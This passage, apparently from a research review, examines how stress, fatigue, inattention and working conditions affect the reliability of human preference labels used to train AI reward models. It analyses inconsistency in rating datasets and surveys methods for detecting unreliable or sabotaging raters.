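| Carelessness | Random for stray clicks, systematic if the rater picks whatever is quickest to read |
| Dishonesty | Random if the rater only wants the pay, systematic if they want a particular result |
| Altered rater state | Random if judgement becomes less consistent, systematic if it leans one way |

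People who have no real preference can still err in a consistent direction. Wu describes an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned its position as a reason. A developer can keep this habit from favouring any particular kind of answer by randomising which side each answer appears on. Randomising doesn't help with a habit of choosing the longer answer, because an answer is the same length on either side.

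Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, and found that the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. They conclude that inconsistency is not symmetric noise. But part of the difference may come from the scale. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and one who answers at random will average about 50, well below a careful score for a clearly dangerous prompt.

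### How stress could change a choice

A passing state such as stress could change what a rater wants or how well they judge which answer provides it. The Bradley-Terry model can represent both if its terms depend on the state $s$:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma\big(\mu_s\,[u_s(A) - u_s(B)]\big)$$

Here $u_s(A)$ is how much the person values answer A in that state, and $\mu_s$ is how consistently they act on what they value. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also let a rater's scores depend on the rater's state, but they don't include a separate term for consistency.

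Suppose a rested rater has a consistency of 1 and values A 0.4 more than B. They will choose A about 60% of the time. If stress halves their consistency, that falls to about 55%. If stress instead makes them value B 0.4 more than A, they will choose A about 40% of the time.

Errors can look like a change in preferences. Suppose two people prefer the safer of two lotteries in 2 choices out of 10, but one of them mistakenly picks the other lottery 10% of the time. The error-prone person will make 2.6 safe choices on average and seem more cautious. If both preferred the safer lottery in 8 choices out of 10, the error-prone person would average 7.4 and seem bolder. A researcher who only counts safe choices could mistake either result for a change in attitude to risk.

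### Acute stress and choices about money

Experiments on how stress affects risk taking have produced conflicting results. Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, list 16 earlier experiments that used similar methods. Five found no significant effect, five found more risk taking in at least some people or conditions, three found less, and three found both. Only two of the 16 took any account of errors in people's choices.

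Parslow and Rose designed an experiment with 194 participants to separate errors from preferences. The stressed group gave a speech in a mock job interview and did mental arithmetic under observation. All participants then made a series of choices between two lotteries, one that stayed the same and one that steadily improved. They could switch to the improving lottery at any point, but switching back counted as an error regardless of their taste for risk.

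Stress had no significant effect on risk attitudes, and an additional Bayesian analysis gave substantial evidence that they did not change. The experiment had a 90% chance of detecting an effect of about half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a smaller one. An exploratory analysis suggested that women became slightly more cautious under stress.

Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, used an equation of the same form as the one above. On each of two days, 120 participants put an arm in either icy or lukewarm water for three minutes, then made 150 choices between a gamble and a sure amount. Stress did not change their attitude to risk, how much more they weighed losses than gains, or their consistency. The estimated consistency was 25.9 without stress and 25.8 with it. It rose to 34.3 on the second day, so practice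 had a larger effect than stress. A rater's labels could likewise drift because of experience rather than stress.

Stress also has no clear effect on whether people take a small sum now or wait for a larger one. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues combined 11 experiments in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (2024) and found an average effect of −0.18 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.57 to 0.20, which doesn't rule out a moderate effect. An earlier meta-analysis had found that people under more stress preferred immediate rewards, but it included studies that measured stress with questionnaires about people's lives. Those studies can't show that stress caused the preference, though they do cover long-lasting stress, which a few minutes in a laboratory can't reproduce.

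### Stress, memory and attention

There is better evidence that stress impairs some of the abilities people use to judge. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined 51 studies with 2,486 participants in total. Stress reduced working memory, the ability to keep information in mind and update it, by 0.20 standard deviations, which means the average stressed person does worse than about 58% of unstressed people. The reduction was 0.30 standard deviations for tasks that placed a heavy load on memory. For tasks that didn't, it was 0.05 and not statistically significant.

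Cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between rules, also fell by 0.30, though this estimate rests on six studies with 280 participants. The results for inhibition are disputed. Shields and colleagues found that stress made people better at holding back a habitual response but worse at ignoring distractions. Dang (2017), in a commentary on *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, argued that they had put several tasks in the wrong category. Shields (2017) replied in *Response* that the categories followed earlier research.

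Comparing two long answers probably demands a lot of working memory, and checking them for accuracy, tone and safety may require mental flexibility. If the laboratory results carry over, stress should impair these comparisons more than it impairs choices between two short replies. However, the effects are modest, and the studies don't estimate how many wrong labels stress would cause.

### Lost sleep

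One short night of sleep mainly affects attention. *Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness and cognitive function* (2024) combines 44 studies in which people had between two and six hours in bed. Their reactions slowed by about 0.5 standard deviations, and lapses of attention increased by about as much. There was no significant effect on working memory or inhibition. A tired rater may therefore still be able to compare two answers well but skip the sentence that contains a mistake.

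*Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a review of 25 articles, reports that 16 of them linked lost sleep to poorer decisions. In one, several nights of short sleep reduced people's ability to combine different sources of information more than a whole night without sleep did. Counting articles doesn't show how large the effect is, and the articles measured very different kinds of decision.

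Sleep loss also changes how people feel. In *Sleep loss and emotion*, Palmer, Bower and colleagues (2024) combined 154 studies and found that sleep loss reduced positive feelings by 0.27 to 1.14 standard deviations, depending on the type of sleep loss. It also raised anxiety by about 0.6 standard deviations and weakened responses to emotional material by 0.20 to 0.53. A tired rater might therefore respond less to a moving reply, or to a cold one, but the participants in these studies weren't judging chatbots.

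### Mental fatigue and the parole judges

Two famous claims about tired decision-makers rest on much weaker evidence. According to the first, the theory of ego depletion, self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. A 2010 meta-analysis by Martin Hagger and colleagues estimated the effect at about 0.6 standard deviations. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested the theory with a shared procedure and found an effect close to zero. People do get tired and lose concentration, but developers shouldn't assume that each difficult comparison uses up a rater's capacity for the next.

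The other claim comes from a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings by Shai Danziger and colleagues. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate recovered after a meal break. Critics pointed out that the cases weren't in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer, who tended to be less successful, often came last. Favourable decisions also took longer, and judges may have avoided starting long cases just before a break.

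*A meta-analysis of blood glucose effects on human decision making* (2016) reports that low blood sugar makes people decide more intuitively when the decision has nothing to do with food. Intuitive decisions need not be harsher, so this finding doesn't resolve the dispute. The dispute matters for preference data because raters' choices can also change during a session if the prompts change.

### Time pressure and mood

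People generally make more mistakes when they have to decide quickly. The extra mistakes are likely to fall mostly on close comparisons, where a little more reading could change the choice. Wu found that errors on close pairs damaged a reward model the most. A deadline can also produce systematic errors if raters take the same shortcut, such as judging each answer by its opening lines.

Mood could affect a choice even when the rater has plenty of time. According to feelings-as-information theory, people partly judge a thing by how they feel while considering it, and can mistake a feeling from elsewhere for a reaction to the thing. In a 1983 study by Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, people telephoned on sunny days reported more satisfaction with their lives than people telephoned on rainy days. The difference disappeared when the interviewer mentioned the weather first. Later studies with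 far larger samples found little or no effect of weather on life satisfaction, so the size of such effects is in doubt.

If moods carry over in this way, a rater in a low mood might mark both answers down when scoring them separately. A comparison removes any shift that affects both answers equally, so the mood could change which one the rater prefers only if it affected one more than the other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an effect of this kind, in which distressed raters favour answers that offer immediate validation.

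### How much carries over to preference labels

Most of the experiments on stress and sleep described here involved money, memory or reaction times, and none measured which of two chatbot answers people preferred. For example, *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* reports that losing sleep before learning something has an average effect on memory of 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large. But raters can usually scroll back and reread an answer, so this finding may have little bearing on their work.

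Shields and colleagues note that most studies use brief stress because researchers can hardly impose chronic stress on people for an experiment. Raters, however, may face months of insecure work or upsetting material. Public evidence of such strain comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence about preference raters is limited.

Tired or stressed raters will probably miss more details, especially in long answers. It is much less certain that stress shifts their preferences in a consistent direction. The experiments on money show little sign of such a shift, but preferring a risky lottery is very different from preferring a comforting reply.

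### Changed wants and poorer judgement need different remedies

If a rater has only become less consistent, a developer trying to estimate the rater's usual preference can collect more labels or give less weight to labels made under strain. If the rater has started to rely on a shortcut, such as choosing the shorter answer, more labels from the same conditions won't help, but rest or a smaller workload might.

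If a rater's wants have changed, the label may accurately record what they want now. Someone who has just had bad news may really prefer a gentle answer to a thorough one. A developer needs an ethical reason to replace that preference with the one the person would have on a calm day. Slovic's work makes the replacement even harder to justify, because a person who builds a preference on the spot may have had no earlier one for stress to distort.

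Choices alone can only partly separate these cases. Lower consistency weakens all of a person's preferences, while a new wish for comfort mainly affects pairs in which one answer is more comforting. But a shortcut can look just like a new wish. *Making decisions immediately post-stress* reports that stressed participants chose a risky option less often, but the safe option also took less mental effort, so they may have been avoiding effort as much as risk.

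While a rater is still tired or upset, a developer could test whether the rater took a shortcut by pointing out what they missed. For example, if the rater chose the gentler of two answers about medication, the developer could show them that this answer gives the wrong dose. A rater who then switches had probably overlooked the error, while one who keeps their choice may want reassurance more than accuracy.

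## How unreliable are the preferences that models are trained on?

People often judge the same material differently the second time they see it. In one 2026 test, raters who compared the same two chatbot answers again after three days chose the same one 68% of the time. In the most detailed study of the problem, Ghafouri and colleagues counted contradictions in 20% of similar pairs in one public dataset and 36% in another. But many of these are differences that a careful rater would also produce.

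### Searching two datasets for contradictions

Most preference datasets can't show whether a rater is consistent, because raters rarely judge the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues chose two that contain repeats or near-repeats. The first, PRISM, holds 68,371 scored answers from 1,500 people, according to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). The second comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Participants rated users' requests rather than a chatbot's answers, so PluriHarms is only indirect evidence about preference labels.

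Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar prompts that the same person had rated. They measured similarity with a small language model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. Identical prompts have a similarity of 1, and the cutoff was 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart, about one standard deviation of the differences in each dataset. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

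Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%. The higher figure seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that, for each opening prompt, PRISM participants scored answers from up to four models. Many pairs in the larger pool therefore probably contain two different answers to the same prompt, which a rater has good reason to score differently.

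### What the PRISM cases contain

The smaller pool has the same weakness, since only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs involve the same answer, and only 44 involve the same answer from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these 44 pairs into their taxonomy's four categories: 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. The non-attitudes include the greeting that one person scored at 10, 50 and 100. Those three scores form three pairs, so that person may account for three of the 44.

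The sorting rules partly determined the outcome. They treated greetings and thanks as content on which nobody could plausibly hold a preference, and all 18 such cases were classified as non-attitudes. Only four cases involved contested values, although Ghafouri and colleagues argue that unreliable answers matter most in such cases.

The rating tool may also explain some of the differences. PRISM participants moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" without seeing the number it recorded. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe include a score of exactly 50, which is what a slider left in the middle would record. After the opening turn, participants also scored two answers from the same model side by side. If the model wrote the same answer twice, a participant could have given it two different scores within a minute. That would be odd, but it would not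 be a change of mind over time.

### Seven pairs of prompts

The PluriHarms result depends on only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. In the other four, they expected raters to find one prompt more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. The table's last column shows how many raters clearly departed from these expectations, by more than 30 points on the equivalent pairs or by more than 15 points in the wrong direction on the others.

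| Subject of the two prompts | Expected rating | Average scores | Clear departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | Equal | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | Equal | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | Equal | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Gaining children's trust online | First higher | 85.9 and 79.5 | 3.0% |
| Records of school students | Second higher | 28.4 and 51.1 | 7.4% |
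| Cruelty to a cat | Second higher | 68.2 and 74.2 | 10.0% |
| Objects used for self-injury | Second higher | 63.1 and 68.4 | 11.2% |

The 15-point rule doesn't account for these expectations. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as Ghafouri and colleagues expected. Raters clearly departed from the expectations in 78 of the 673 cases, or 11.6%, which is a better estimate of how often they contradicted themselves.

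Even that figure depends on one researcher's view of which prompts are equivalent. One person gave the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0, possibly because the prompts differ in substance. The first mentions ignoring alarms, while the second is about maximising power output. Raters as a group also scored the first about 15 points higher, so some people may have seen a real difference. In the app pair, more than a fifth of raters moved by over 30 points, but their shifts nearly cancelled, leaving the two averages only about a point apart. Wording therefore produced something close to random error in the app pair and a systematic shift in the reactor pair.

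Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people on two reworded pairs of PluriHarms prompts. Two of them (about 13%) changed at least one score by 15 points or more.

### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

For their analysis of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure, which needs no repeated prompts. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and the analysis kept only labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, they then calculated

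$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

Each random set contains as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 1 means a person's scores within a theme vary as much as scores picked at random, and a low ratio means the person scores the theme's prompts similarly. Most people's average ratio was below 1. The 13-point gap in harm scores between the stricter, more consistent half of raters and the rest is based on this measure. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

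Dividing by each rater's own spread partly corrects for the lack of room near the top of the scale, because someone who scores everything near 100 has little variance in both the numerator and the denominator. It doesn't help when a rater reaches the top only on the gravest themes. Suppose two people would rank five self-harm prompts in the same order. The more lenient rater scores them 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The stricter rater thinks even the mildest prompt deserves 100, so all five get the same score. If random sets of each person's scores have an average variance of 500, the ratio is 0.5 for the lenient rater and 0 for the stricter one, although both judged equally carefully.

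PluriHarms creates another difficulty because Li and colleagues deliberately wrote versions of each request at different levels of harm. A single theme can include both an academic question and a request for dangerous instructions. A person who tells them apart will have widely spread scores within the theme, while someone who marks anything about self-harm as dangerous will look consistent. The 13-point gap may therefore partly reflect a difference between people who judge a request's details and people who judge its topic.

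Its practical effect is also smaller than Ghafouri and colleagues report. Filtering out inconsistent raters shifts average ratings by about 6.6 points, not over 13. The larger figure is the difference between the average ratings of the consistent and inconsistent halves, and dropping one half of an evenly divided pool moves the average by about half that difference.

They also report that filtering changes the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. These total 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure may add the two comparisons. If so, removing the less consistent raters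 changed about 11% of verdicts.

Some of those changes would happen with any smaller pool of raters. Li and colleagues chose their prompts to be borderline, planning 64% of them for the middle three of 11 harm levels, and verdicts on borderline prompts change easily. Dropping a random half of the raters would show how many verdicts change by chance.

### Inattention, noise models and rater traits

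PluriHarms lends some support to the reply by Ghafouri and colleagues that inattention doesn't explain all the contradictions. Li and colleagues excluded 8 of 108 participants for failing any of three checks, and the rest rated plainly harmful prompts 92 on average and plainly benign ones 7. But participants had to rate 150 prompts after answering 60 questions about themselves. The median participant finished the whole task in 65 minutes, which left less than half a minute per prompt, and three checks could easily miss someone who skimmed now and then.

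A more technical objection is that better statistical models could account for the inconsistency, for instance by giving each rater their own error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but argue that a single noise term doesn't distinguish people with no opinion from people whose opinion depends on the wording, and that the two need different treatment. They add that standard noise models don't account well for a tendency towards leniency. This second argument is weaker, since a model can include a leniency term for each rater, although that term wouldn't show whether a lenient score came from a tolerant person or an indifferent one.

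Ghafouri and colleagues found that rater traits had at most small effects on inconsistency among 97 PluriHarms raters. They tested age, sex, race, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of online abuse and psychological measures. After accounting for these traits, about half of the remaining variation was between harm themes and about 11% was between people. Screening out certain kinds of people would therefore do little to reduce inconsistency. None of these traits captures a rater's state during the task, so tiredness or distress could still matter.

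Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters improves a trained model. To collect better evidence, they propose that developers show each rater 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

### When people repeat a comparison

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether people repeat their preferences. Participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51, or 68%. When they had first called an answer "much better", they repeated the choice 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for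 "slightly better".

To see what this implies about single labels, suppose each choice matches the person's settled preference with probability $q$, independently of the other. Two choices then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which is 68% when $q$ is 80%. On that assumption, one label in five is a random error. The true rate is probably lower, because the test also counted a move to "about the same" as a failure to repeat the choice, and some people may really have changed their minds. With only ten participants, the estimate is rough in any case. The difference between strong and slight preferences fits what one would expect, though, and it shows what a developer loses by reducing both to the same binary label. The researchers themselves tested their reward model only on the "much better" comparisons.

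### Agreement between raters

Developers more often measure whether different people agree. Researchers usually quote figures from 2022, when OpenAI reported that its InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic reported about 63% agreement between its crowdworkers and its own researchers. Comparable figures for today's commercial models are scarce. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank) cites an analysis which found that major developers virtually stopped reporting on raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

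How unreliable preferences appear can depend heavily on how an analyst counts ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could call a pair equal. Two people gave the same verdict 44% of the time, but they chose opposite winners only 10% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, one person saw a difference and the other didn't. If a developer doesn't allow ties, the second person has to choose, and the resulting label may be close to random.

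Low agreement between people can occur even when each person is reliable. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two answers were, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. But when the same people saw a pair again after a substantial delay, in reverse order, their ratings were highly stable. They seem to have had settled but different ideas of what makes two texts mean the same thing.

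Something similar probably happens in preference data. Zhang and colleagues, cited by Xu and colleagues, found that raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. The rest came from ambiguous prompts or differences in taste, so using more careful raters would not remove them.

### How many raters does an item need?

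*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) studied how many judgements per item developers need to evaluate a model. It simulated raters based on real datasets of toxic comments, chatbot safety and similar subjects, then varied the number of items and raters per item to see when a comparison of two models would be reliable.

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude from this work that the usual one to five raters are often too few, and that an evaluation often needs more than ten. For example, if 55% of all possible raters would call a prompt harmful, the majority of a panel of five would call it harmful only 59% of the time, and two separate panels would disagree in nearly half of cases. Even a panel of 101 would match the majority view of the wider population only about 84% of the time.

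The best number of raters per item depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Korn and Welty recommend adding items rather than raters when checking a model against the majority verdict. Capturing the range of opinion takes more raters per item, but about 1,000 judgements in total can be enough if the developer divides them well between items and raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) had already found that as many as 100 judgements per item can be worthwhile on a fixed budget.

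These simulations can still underestimate how many raters are needed if they treat each judgement as coming from a new person. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) tracked how raters behave across items, the best number of raters per item on one measure of error rose from 9 to 20 for toxic comments and from 40 to 100 for chatbot safety. All of this research concerns evaluation. A single label per comparison is less of a problem when training a reward model, as long as the errors are random, because the model can combine evidence from many similar comparisons.

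### Contractors who use AI or choose the worst answer

Research participants know that someone is studying their judgements. Commercial raters have different incentives, and some don't make the judgements themselves. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reports that companies working for OpenAI removed several contractors for using AI. Some of the companies' OpenAI projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, whose tasks include rating and criticising ChatGPT's responses. One contractor said such dismissals were frequent. Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter.

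Other contractors review the work for signs of AI, such as repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and unusually fast completion. Their instructions forbid them to use AI-detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable, or to reveal why they suspect someone. Mercor, which hires contractors for this work, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. Most of these signs appear only in written work, so a rater who lets a chatbot choose between two answers leaves little evidence apart from their speed.

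Labels that raters get from a chatbot could even look more reliable than honest ones, because AI judges agree with each other more often than people do. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two AI judges gave exactly the same verdict 82% of the time, nearly twice the rate for two people. But AI judges can agree and still be wrong about what people want. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge predicted users' choices with only 59.6% accuracy, and automatic judges favoured personalised answers far more often than the users did. If many raters consult the same chatbot, its biases add systematic error to the data.

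Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and sometimes sabotaged the training by choosing answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst one. This is one anonymous account, so we can't tell from it how common sabotage is. The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference among hundreds of raters, which is probably right for clear comparisons. But where careful raters are split 55 to 45, saboteurs who always pick the worse answer need to be only just over 9% of the pool to reverse the result.

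### Deadlines, pay and distressing material

A Guardian article by Varsha Bansal, quoted in Casilli's (2025) *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, describes the working conditions of people who assess Google's AI products for the contractor GlobalLogic. Bansal interviewed ten current and former workers. One of them, Rachael Sawyer, had to complete dozens of tasks a day within ten minutes each. She said the pressure led to anxiety and panic attacks, and that her employer gave her no mental health support. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports wages of $16 to $21 an hour, tight deadlines and rapidly changing guidelines.

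Google replied that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms or models. If so, these workers' mistakes would distort how Google evaluates its products more than they would affect the products themselves. The articles also don't include any ratings, so they can't show whether the pressure made the workers' judgements worse.

Older reports describe even shorter deadlines. OSnews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked* recounts that documents Bloomberg obtained in 2023 gave Google's raters as little as three minutes to check an answer. That is enough time to read about 700 words once, but not to look anything up. Workers without specialist training assessed answers about medication doses and state laws. Some earned as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

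Many raters also have little job security. An AFP article that Casilli reproduces in *New Report by AFP* describes most data labellers as freelancers or short-term workers without employee protections. GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025, after several had complained about pay discrepancies. A rater with so little security may guess rather than report that a deadline is too short or an instruction makes no sense.

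There is less evidence about distressing material. The PluriHarms participants, who were paid $15 an hour, judged prompts about child grooming, self-injury and cruelty to animals, but a single research session is very different from months of such work. OpenAI's contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, which can include personal information, but Cox does not report how often they come across upsetting ones.

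Much stronger accounts of harm come from content moderation. The Nation (2025) cites a 2023 Time investigation that found OpenAI had paid Kenyan contractors less than $2 an hour to identify violent and abusive content. Those workers were labelling the material itself rather than choosing between chatbot answers, so their experience doesn't show what preference raters have to read or for how long, though it is a reason to find out.

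## Can unreliable raters be identified from their labels?

Raters who choose at random are fairly easy to find, because their labels match other people's no more often than they would by chance. Raters who go wrong only on close comparisons are much harder to find. When someone often disagrees with everyone else, their labels alone don't show whether they are careless or want something different from a chatbot.

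### Tests and spot checks

Developers and survey researchers have several simple ways to check on raters.

| Tool | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Screening test before hiring | People who can't do the task or misunderstand the instructions | Anyone whose effort drops once they have the job |
| Ordinary-looking questions with known answers | Raters who don't read the answers | Errors on close comparisons, which have no known answer |
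| Attention checks, such as "select the first option" | Raters who skip the text altogether | Skimmers who notice the instruction, and attentive people who judge badly |
| The same comparison shown twice | Raters who choose at random | Raters who follow a shortcut, such as always choosing the longer answer |
| Agreement with an expert or with colleagues | Raters who choose at random or apply the wrong criterion | The difference between a mistake and an unusual taste |

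For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened one group of raters partly by how often their trial judgements agreed with its researchers'. A second group, hired without a screening test, agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened raters did (77% compared with 73%). Passing a screening test doesn't guarantee better labels later, but OpenAI didn't set up this comparison to test screening, so it doesn't show that screening is useless.

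In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared known-answer questions with attention checks. They paid 90 people on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, to choose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were checks, and participants earned a bonus only if they got both right. For half the participants, the checks were ordinary comparisons with a very clear answer. For the other half, the same two comparisons had an extra line telling them which answer to select.

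People who passed the known-answer questions got 92.2% of the other seven comparisons right, and people who failed got 81.1%. For the attention checks, people who passed got 90.3% and people who failed got 83.3%. The known-answer questions separated good raters from bad ones more clearly, by 11 points rather than 7. But one mistake in seven comparisons changes a person's accuracy by 14 points, and each version had only 45 participants, so the difference between the two tools could easily be chance. One of the printed attention checks also told participants to select the more harmful answer, which contradicted the main instruction, so some people may have failed because they followed the main instruction.

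Failing a check is also weak evidence that any one person is unreliable. People who failed the known-answer questions averaged only about 1.3 mistakes in seven.

Known-answer questions are hard to write for preferences, since most comparisons have no right answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most certain, after experts have checked them. On most of the six public datasets they examined, the model's predictions for the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about matched the recorded preferences more than 90% of the time. Questions chosen this way are fair but easy, so they show whether a rater reads the answers but not how well the rater judges close pairs, where Wu found that errors harm a reward model most. A developer also needs several dozen such questions, because raters can learn to recognise a handful.

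Raters may also adjust their effort to the test. If a rater's effort were fixed, the chance of a wrong verdict would fall exponentially as the developer added checks. But a rater who knows the bonus threshold can save effort by staying just above it, which keeps every result near the threshold. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that, if the developer wants to hold effort at a chosen level, the variance of the pass-or-fail result can fall only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of checks. Going from 25 checks to 100 reduces the variance by a factor of about 2.4.

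### How many labels an expert would have to check

A manager or senior rater can inspect a sample of each person's labels, but close comparisons make this expensive. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that a rater judges carefully a fraction $\eta$ of the time and otherwise flips a coin. If careful raters choose answer A with probability $p$, and the expert chooses it with probability $p_e$, the chance that the rater and the expert agree is

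$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose a comparison is so clear that a fully careful rater and the expert each choose A 95% of the time. The careful rater then agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, while a coin-flipper agrees 50% of the time. If the careful rater and the expert each choose A only 60% of the time, they agree just 52% of the time, and the expert would need a very large sample to tell the careful rater from the coin-flipper.

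Most comparisons were close in three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined. In those three, even an ideal test would need experts to inspect 100 to 500 labels per rater. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check would mean inspecting 10% to 50% of the labels, which might be enough work that the experts could do the rating themselves instead.

Like Ghafouri and colleagues, they recommend showing raters some comparisons twice. In their model, a rater repeats a choice with probability

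$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that a rater who is paying full attention still ends up guessing. This test compares people only with themselves, so it doesn't penalise unusual tastes. However, it works well only if $\delta$ is small, which may not be true. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68% of their choices after three days, and by this formula $\eta(1-\delta)$ would be 0.36. Either those participants judged carefully about a third of the time, or careful people often choose differently on another day. The repeated labels fit both explanations.

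### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Spot checks use only a small part of what raters produce. The Dawid-Skene method uses every label, and it needs neither an expert nor known answers. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published it in 1979 for cases in which several doctors had assessed the same patients and nobody knew the correct assessment. The method estimates the true labels and the raters' accuracy together:

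1. Guess the true label of every comparison, usually by majority vote.
2. Score each rater by how often their labels match the guesses.
3. Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to raters with higher scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

The weights follow from the rules of probability. Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be the better answer before anyone votes, that raters make their mistakes independently, and that rater $j$ is right with probability $q_j$. When this rater chooses A, the odds that A is better rise by a factor of $q_j/(1-q_j)$. On a logarithmic scale multiplying becomes adding, so each vote counts for

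$$w_j = \log\frac{q_j}{1-q_j}$$

A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of log 9, or 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of log 1.5, or 0.41. If the first rater disagrees with five of the second kind, whose weights add up to 2.03, the first rater still has a 54% chance of being right. With a sixth rater on the other side, the group would be more likely to be right.

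A rater who chooses at random gets a weight of zero. A saboteur who picks the worse answer nine times in ten gets a weight of −2.20, so the method counts their votes in reverse. Once a developer has recognised this consistent sabotage, the saboteur's labels are as informative as those of a rater who picks the better answer nine times in ten.

For example, suppose five raters label the same ten comparisons. In the first nine, Ana and Ben each disagree with the majority once, on different comparisons, while Cal, Dee and Eli each disagree with it three times. On the tenth, Ana and Ben choose A and the other three choose B.

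| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben, each | 8 of 10 match, weight 1.39 | 9 of 10 match, weight 2.20 |
| Cal, Dee and Eli, each | 7 of 10 match, weight 0.85 | 6 of 10 match, weight 0.41 |
| Total weight for A on the tenth | 2.77 | 4.39 |
| Total weight for B on the tenth | 2.54 | 1.22 |
| Estimated chance that A is better | 56% | 96% |

The majority vote initially makes B the winner of the tenth comparison. Once the votes have weights, Ana and Ben narrowly outweigh the other three, and the label changes to A. That change raises Ana's and Ben's scores and lowers everyone else's, so the second round is much more confident. A third round changes nothing. (The full method carries probabilities from round to round rather than firm guesses.)

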